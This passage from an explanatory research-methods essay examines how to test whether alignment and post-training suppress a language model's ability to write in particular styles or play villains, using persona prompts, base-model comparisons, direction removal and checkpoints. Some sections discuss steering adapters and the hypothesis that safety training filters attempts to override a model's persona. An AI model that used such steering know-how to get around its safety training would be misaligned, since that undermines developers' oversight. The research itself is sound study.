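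The texts got plainer. In one story, Qwen's wind had "whispered its secrets" through an oak tree. After the removal, the story opened with "The rain came down so hard as we walked through it." The researchers had shown the model no plain prose to copy, so it must have learned to write that way earlier. This makes the method attractive as a test of ability.

Removing the direction also lowered the quality of the texts. A judge model scored them about three quarters of a point below the originals on a five-point scale, for both fluency and relevance, and one of Llama's essays became ungrammatical. Stronger settings of $\alpha$ harmed quality further. Pangram may have failed to flag some texts because of this lower quality. With the direction removed, Pangram flagged about 30% of Llama's texts, but four other detectors, which the researchers found less accurate, still flagged at least 75%.

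Steering a model away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis sometimes produced mystical prose that nobody had asked for, so even if steering made the prose plainer, that wouldn't show the model could write in a requested style. To learn about unrhymed verse, a researcher could remove the direction and then repeat the Brooklyn poet prompt. If the poet stops rhyming only once the direction is gone, the default had been stopping the prompt from working. She would also need to test the removal without the persona, because if that stops the rhyming too, the persona added nothing.

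### How much each test adds

These tests differ most in how much they add to the model. Researchers can compare them roughly by the size of that addition, much as Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured a task by the length of the shortest program that performs it.

| Test | What the researcher supplies | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Persona or instruction | A sentence or two | 0.1 kB |
| Fine-tuning on one demonstration | One worked answer | 1 kB |
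| Expert iteration | 32,000 right-or-wrong marks | 4 kB |
| Removing a direction | About 4,000 numbers | 8 kB |
| Samples in the prompt | 20 excerpts | 20 kB |
| Fine-tuning on 200 poems | The poems | 200 kB |
| Fine-tuning on an author's complete works | About 3 million tokens | 12 MB |

Success near the top of the table is strong evidence that the model already had the ability, because so little of it could have come from the researcher. Success at the bottom shows mainly that the model can learn the style. Failure is most informative at the bottom, because a model that still can't produce a style after good-quality training on millions of words of it probably lacks something more basic.

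Size is only a rough guide to how much a method supplies. The 8 kB for a direction probably overstates this, since the numbers come from comparing two models and specify what to remove. They include no example of the style that appears afterwards, whereas twenty excerpts are examples of the style the researcher wants, which a model can copy.

Expert iteration can mislead in the opposite direction, because a long enough process of trial and error can build a skill from very little information. Programs have learned to play chess extremely well by playing against themselves, starting with little more than the rules. The number of rounds therefore matters as well as the number of marks. A model that drops rhyme after two or three rounds almost certainly knew how to already, but if it takes thousands, the training may have built the skill.

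It is practical to run the tests from the top and stop at the first one that works. If Birch had written unrhymed verse after training on one poem, there would be no need to debate what it had learned from the other 199.

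## Inferring the effects of alignment from prompted outputs

If Birch writes unrhymed verse after training on a single poem, it was very probably able to do so all along. But the researcher still doesn't know whether alignment training made the style rare, because prompting a finished model can't show what it was like before that training.

Researchers often draw conclusions about alignment from prompted outputs. Villain roles are a natural subject for such studies, because training a chatbot to be honest and harmless might well make it bad at playing liars and murderers.

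### Eight hundred characters

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had chatbots play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. The levels ranged from paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had assigned each character a level and a list of traits. In the prompt, the researchers told the chatbot that it was an expert actor, gave it the character's name and profile, and described the scene.

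Language models also judged the results. They listed every point where the portrayal contradicted the character's traits and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score for fidelity to the character was

$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$

Here $D$ is the sum of the severity ratings, $D_m$ is the highest rating, and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to go wrong in a longer dialogue. A character who speaks ten times, with one lapse of severity 3 and another of severity 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.5, or 3.7.

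| Moral level | Mean fidelity | Traits per character | Share of the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | 3.21 | 6.2 | 23.6% |
| 2. Flawed but good | 3.14 | 6.1 | 46.3% |
| 3. Egoists | 2.71 | 6.0 | 27.5% |
| 4. Villains | 2.62 | 6.8 | 2.6% |

Fidelity fell by 0.59 from paragons to villains, and nearly three quarters of the drop came between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. The formula lowers fidelity by roughly the same amount for one more minor lapse per character or four fewer turns of dialogue.

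Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety alignment. Their best evidence is that negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among the villains, the traits with the highest penalties were "hypocritical" (3.55), "deceitful" (3.54) and "selfish" (3.52), which are close to the opposite of what developers train assistants to be. The drop persisted whether the prompt said "You are the character" or "You are playing the role", and letting the models reason before answering didn't help.

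One scene from a fantasy novel illustrates the failure. Maeve, a scheming queen, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. GLM-4.6, the model with the highest villain score, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match, with insults from Maeve and shoving and grabbing from Erawan. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than plain aggression. They need an assumption like this because, if training had simply made the model avoid harm, we would expect a kinder Maeve.

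They also point out that the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, but much lower at playing villains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 10th out of 18 in the villain ranking, and Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th.

### Other explanations for the drop

The rankings are weak evidence, because the models come from different companies and differ in far more than their safety training. They also don't closely match the models' reputations for strict safety training. Grok 4 Fast, which is not known for it, came 15th, and its score fell by 0.72 to 0.75 from paragons to villains, depending on whether it reasoned first. That is within the range of drops for the two Claude models, 0.64 to 0.81.

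Villains may simply be harder to write. A manipulator has to hide his aims from the other characters but not from the reader, which takes planning from any writer. The penalties for individual traits offer some support for this explanation. "Loyal" had a higher penalty among paragons (3.43) than "cruel" had among villains (3.33), and loyalty is not an obvious target of safety training. When the loyal character was a villain, the penalty rose to 3.74, though only 23 villains had the trait. Since the trait itself is harmless, the increase suggests that something else about these characters or their scenes made them difficult.

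Monsieur Bamatabois, a cruel and arrogant minor character in *Les Misérables*, was the easiest villain to play, with a penalty of 0.28. An uncomplicated bully is evidently easier to play than a schemer. This fits both the idea that complexity makes villains hard to play and Yi and colleagues' idea that training discourages deception in particular.

Lai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *RoleCDE*, provide evidence that complexity isn't the whole explanation. They gave models dilemmas in which a role's values conflicted with those that alignment training promotes. The models systematically made the morally acceptable decision instead of the one that suited the role. This tendency hardly changed between the three levels of difficulty but varied a lot between kinds of role. Fine-tuning on such dilemmas reduced it, so the models were probably disinclined rather than unable to decide in character.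 But a preference for decent behaviour could also come from pretraining, so these results don't show that alignment training caused it.

Differences in the number of traits can't explain much of the drop. Villains had slightly more traits than the other characters, which gave models more to contradict, but egoists had the fewest and still scored far below the flawed-but-good characters. The scarcity of villains in fiction is an equally poor explanation. Only 2.6% of the characters in the full dataset were villains, so models may have seen relatively few during pretraining, but egoists were more common than paragons and scored almost as low as villains.

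The judges are a more serious problem. The judge marked down Claude's version of the scene because Erawan reveals family history involving his brother, which it labelled out of keeping with his paranoia, but in the novel he rejects Maeve by pointing out that she is his brother's wife. It also marked down GLM-4.6's version because Maeve impersonates that brother, which it labelled reckless and slightly out of character, but in the novel she takes on the forms of two other characters to seduce Erawan. Each objection had a severity of 4. If the judge penalises villains for behaving much as their author wrote them, villains will get low scores however well a model plays them.

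A simple check is to have the same judge score the novelists' own dialogue. If the original villains also scored about 0.6 below the original heroes, safety alignment would not be needed to explain the gap in the models' scores. Yi and colleagues report scores only for dialogue written by models.

They also tested no base models. All 18 entries in their ranking are finished chatbots, so the study has the same gap as Shigemura's study of miracles. DeepSeek had published the base version of its V3 model, so they could have made the comparison for at least one system. Without that comparison, the study shows only that these judges gave chatbots lower scores for villains than for heroes, and safety alignment is a reasonable hypothesis about why.

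### Why the test is partly circular

Adding a base model to the villain study would help, but giving it the same prompt would not be enough. "You are an expert actor" is an instruction, and models learn to follow instructions mostly in post-training.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that models learn to follow persona prompts during instruction tuning. If so, a persona test depends on the training whose effects it is supposed to measure. Suppose a base model ignores the expert-actor prompt and continues with a list of acting tips. It would score very badly at playing a villain, and the post-trained version would score much better. This wouldn't show that post-training had improved the model's understanding of villainy, because it may only have taught the model to play the role.

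Hu and colleagues assert this claim more than they test it, and their evidence is indirect. All six of their models were already post-trained, and by "base model" they mean a model without a persona prompt. Models that had been optimised more for system prompts responded more strongly to personas. Their accuracy on a test of factual knowledge fell further, but they also refused more harmful requests. In one comparison, a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. Models that developers had fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, whose training set contained no safety examples, refused 0% of harmful requests with or without this persona. Hu and colleagues conclude that a persona can only amplify behaviour that remains after the model's training.

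More direct evidence comes from *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025), which scored how well individual sentences fitted an assigned persona. The base version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.41 out of 1, and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.65. The base models also produced fewer valid answers, which suggests they had trouble following the instruction rather than portraying the characters.

In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) obtained an even lower score from a base model. He trained an adapter, a small add-on to a model's weights, using 800 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they began "You are honest" or "You are dishonest". The adapter learned to push the model's internal activations in either direction. Clark tested it on 1,360 moral dilemmas with yes-or-no answers. His measure of steerability counts answers that change in the intended direction, subtracts those that change in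 the wrong one, and includes a penalty for changes on unrelated questions.

The base version of OLMo 3 7B scored 0.0. Clark suggests this may be because it did not follow instructions. That is plausible, because the adapter learns from how differently the model responds to the two personas, and a model that doesn't treat "You are dishonest" as an instruction may respond to both in much the same way. The zero is therefore poor evidence that OLMo's base model couldn't write a dishonest character. Its large pretraining corpus would have included plenty of them.

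The circularity is only partial, because base models respond to descriptions of characters in a suitable form. Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play began with base models continuing a script. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) avoids instructions by pruning a network (removing some of its weights) to leave a part that expresses a particular persona. With the most effective method, the base version of Llama 2 13B scored 66.0% on a measure of wealth-seeking and the instruction-tuned version scored 70.5%. The two versions were also within five points of each other with the other methods. Much of what distinguishes one persona from another therefore seems to exist before instruction tuning, even if the habit of obeying a persona prompt comes later.

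A researcher can use this by giving the base model a document instead of an instruction. For the villain study, the document could be a play script with a cast list that describes each character, followed by the start of the scene. For poetry, it could be the title page of an anthology with a short biography of the Brooklyn poet. If the base model still doesn't respond, she should try other documents before concluding anything about the style.

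### Two models and two prompts

To measure the effect of post-training, a researcher needs to test at least a base model and its post-trained version, each with a neutral prompt and a persona prompt. Both models should receive the same plain text, because a difference in format can account for part of the gap between them, as it did with the texts that Pangram flagged. The researcher can also test the post-trained model in its usual chat format, but should still run the plain-text tests.

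In an invented example, the four cells contain the following rates of unrhymed verse.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Persona prompt | Rise in percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 60% | 40 | 6 |
| Post-trained | 2% | 30% | 28 | 21 |

Post-training clearly made unrhymed verse rarer under both prompts. Whether it also made the model less responsive to the persona depends on the scale.

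The persona raised the rate by 40 percentage points in the base model and by 28 in the post-trained one, so by this measure responsiveness fell by 12 points. In odds, however, the persona had a larger effect after post-training. It multiplied the base model's odds of writing unrhymed verse by six, from 0.25 to 1.5, and the post-trained model's by 21, from about 0.02 to 0.43. Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that multiplication becomes addition. On this scale, the persona added 1.79 in the base model and 3.04 in the post-trained one, so responsiveness rose by 1.25.

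Both calculations are correct, but they use different definitions of "equally responsive". If it means an equal rise in percentage points, the post-trained model should have reached 42% with the persona, but if it means an equal multiplication of the odds, the model should have reached 11%. Any result between 11% and 42% will therefore look like a loss of responsiveness when measured in percentage points and a gain when measured in odds.

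Percentage points are better for describing what a user will notice. Someone who wants unrhymed verse and uses this persona will get it half as often as before. Log-odds are better for investigating what training did. Under the reweighting formula, a reward that favours rhyme equally under every prompt divides the odds of unrhymed verse by the same number each time, which would give the 11%. The post-trained model reached 30%, so its training must have suppressed unrhymed verse less when the prompt called for it. Perhaps training also rewarded the model for playing the part. Publishing all four rates lets readers make either calculation.

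She also needs many poems. With 100 in each cell, the 95% range for the change in responsiveness is about −28 to +4 percentage points, or −0.3 to 2.8 in log-odds. Both ranges include zero, so the example would show no clear change on either scale. With 1,000 poems in each cell, it would show a clear decrease in percentage points and a clear increase in log-odds.

A persona prompt can also change how well a model follows the rest of the request. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same tasks with and without a persona. The persona deepened the expert content but lowered accuracy at strictly following instructions by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. If the Brooklyn poet sometimes writes diary entries instead of poems, counting them as unrhymed verse would exaggerate the persona's effect. Such outputs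 need their own category in all four cells.

The same design would work for villains, with heroes replacing the neutral prompts and villains replacing the persona prompts. If the base model's villains scored about 0.6 below its heroes, post-training would be an unlikely cause of the drop. This comparison also reduces the circularity, because a base model that is bad at playing any character should lose points on both heroes and villains. It won't help if the base model plays both so badly that their scores are all near the bottom, leaving little room for a difference.

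### Separating alignment from the rest of post-training

Even a perfect two-by-two comparison measures the effect of post-training as a whole, and parts of post-training other than alignment training can make a model worse at playing characters.

*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with school mathematics. The researchers trained copies of one starting model on the same kind of problem, with matched training budgets. They used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers for some copies, and reinforcement learning that rewarded any solution with the right final answer for others. They then measured how consistently each copy stayed in character in a separate role-play test.

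| Training on mathematics problems | Consistency in role-play |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 3.19 |
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 2.53 |
| Fine-tuning with persona prompts and ordinary answers | 2.88 |
| Fine-tuning with persona prompts and answers in the persona's style | 3.31 |
| Rewards for right answers | 3.06 |
| Rewards for right answers, with persona prompts | 3.41 |

Fine-tuning on mathematics answers reduced consistency considerably, although nothing in the training concerned honesty or harm. The drop after reward training was small and could be noise. With either method, adding persona prompts to the training raised consistency above its starting level, as long as the fine-tuning answers were in character. Like many researchers, Oh and colleagues call the reward training "alignment", but none of this was alignment training in the narrower sense used here.

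They also explain how rewarding only right answers can change a model's style. In the notation of the reweighting formula, suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Training multiplies the probability of each right answer by $e^{\beta}$ and each wrong one by 1, before rescaling. If the model answers correctly with probability $\mu$ when it writes in a certain style, the probability of that style as a whole is multiplied by

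$\mu e^{\beta} + (1-\mu) = 1 + (e^{\beta} - 1)\mu$

For example, suppose a model explains half its solutions like a kindergartener and half like a textbook. It gets 20% of the kindergarten-style solutions right and 80% of the textbook-style ones. With $\beta = 5$, training multiplies the weight of the kindergarten style by about 30 and that of the textbook style by about 119. After rescaling, the kindergarten style falls from 50% to 20% of solutions because it leads to fewer right answers, even though the reward doesn't depend on style.

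Before running the controlled experiment, Oh and colleagues compared released models by having them solve problems as a kindergartener. Qwen 3 32B has been through reward training of this kind, and Llama 3.1 8B has not. A judge model found Llama more like a kindergartener in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen in 33.0%. Like the ranking of Claude against GLM-4.6, this is weak evidence because Qwen and Llama differ in size, developer and pretraining data as well as in their later training. The controlled experiment avoids this problem by comparing copies of one starting model that differ only in the training under study.

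### Checkpoints from the middle of training

Few researchers can repeat a developer's post-training, but when a developer releases a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage, researchers can test each one to see where the behaviour changed. OLMo 3 is useful for this because its post-training also splits into separate branches. The Instruct branch trains on chat, instruction-following and explicit safety data, and ends with reinforcement learning for human preferences and for refusing harmful requests. The Think branch trains on step-by-step reasoning with answers that a program can check.

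Clark measured the steerability of the checkpoints in both branches.

| Checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B | Instruct branch | Think branch |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| After DPO | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 6.4 |

He hypothesizes that safety training installs something like a filter that blocks attempts to override the model's persona, while training on reasoning leaves the model more flexible. The last row fits this hypothesis, but the middle row fits less well because steerability also fell after DPO in the Think branch.

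However, all these numbers are very small. The same method scored 31.2 on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, and Clark reports that results typically vary by 5 to 7 points between runs that differ only in their random starting point. Every difference in the table is within or close to that range, so the pattern could be due to chance. The experiment also used a trained adapter, so its results may not carry over to persona prompts.

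Even if a larger experiment confirmed the drop in the Instruct branch, the safety data might not be the cause, since that branch's training also covered chat and following instructions. To isolate the effect of the safety data, someone would have to repeat a training stage with that data replaced by the same amount of other data, then compare the results. Dierking and colleagues had this kind of control over their one-sided training, but not over any developer's safety data.

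### Stories from three OpenAI models

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) was an early attempt to follow a model through alignment, using successively released models in place of checkpoints. Hamilton collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models descended from GPT-3. According to OpenAI's published descriptions, davinci-instruct-beta had only instruction tuning, text-davinci-003 added RLHF, and GPT-3.5-turbo added further tuning for conversation.

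The prompts asked for stories and varied the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, as well as the audience and the type of story. Each of these six variables had three options, and there were two ways of wording the request, which makes 1,458 combinations. Each model wrote one story per combination. To look for recurring topics, Hamilton then used a program that groups texts by shared vocabulary.

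GPT-3.5-turbo repeated itself most. The program found clusters of its stories around words such as "kofi, tree, village, man", and characters called Amara, Rachel and Mary kept appearing whoever the author was supposed to be. The program found no coherent topic for most stories by the two earlier models. Hamilton concluded that GPT-3.5-turbo was close to losing the ability to write as different authors, and suspected that too much alignment was the cause.

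Using three models in sequence was a good idea, and it suggests that tuning for conversation caused the repetition, rather than RLHF, the usual explanation. If RLHF had caused it, it should have appeared in text-davinci-003, but it appeared mainly in GPT-3.5-turbo, after the conversational tuning. However, these were separate commercial products, and OpenAI may have changed other things between them.

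The study also lacks most of the two-by-two design. It includes no base model, although the original GPT-3 would have been the obvious choice. Only 18 of each model's stories came from prompts that specified none of the author's four characteristics, too few to measure a default. With one story per combination, nobody can separate a particular author's effect from the ordinary variation between samples.

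Topics are also a doubtful measure of authorship, because an author can write about many subjects in one style. The program failed to find coherent topics in the older models' stories, which might mean that the stories were varied or only that they rambled. A model that learns to write coherent stories could therefore seem less diverse by this measure even if it responded to the requested author as well as before.

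### What different results would support

The conclusions a researcher can draw depend mainly on which models she compared. The table assumes that she has enough samples and that her measure works equally well for every model and prompt.

| Observed pattern | What it supports | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| A finished chatbot plays villains worse than heroes | Villains are harder for this chatbot under this prompt | That post-training, or safety training in particular, made them harder |
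| The base model shows the same gap between villains and heroes | Post-training probably didn't create the gap | That post-training had no effect on how well the model plays either |
| The base model ignores the persona prompt | The model doesn't respond to this prompt | That it can't produce the style |
| The style is common in the base model, rare in the post-trained one, and returns with a persona | Post-training made the style rare without removing the ability | That alignment training was the part responsible |
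| The style is common in the base model and absent from the post-trained one under every prompt tried | Post-training made the style hard to elicit | That the ability is gone, since fine-tuning might restore it |
| The persona's effect shrinks in percentage points but grows in log-odds | The persona still works, but the style appears less often | That the model became more or less responsive in general |
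| The rate drops between two successive checkpoints | Something in that stage caused the drop, given the stages before it | Which data or which method within the stage was responsible |
| The rate drops with safety data in the training set, but not when other data replaces it | The safety data caused the drop in this model | That another developer's safety data would do the same |
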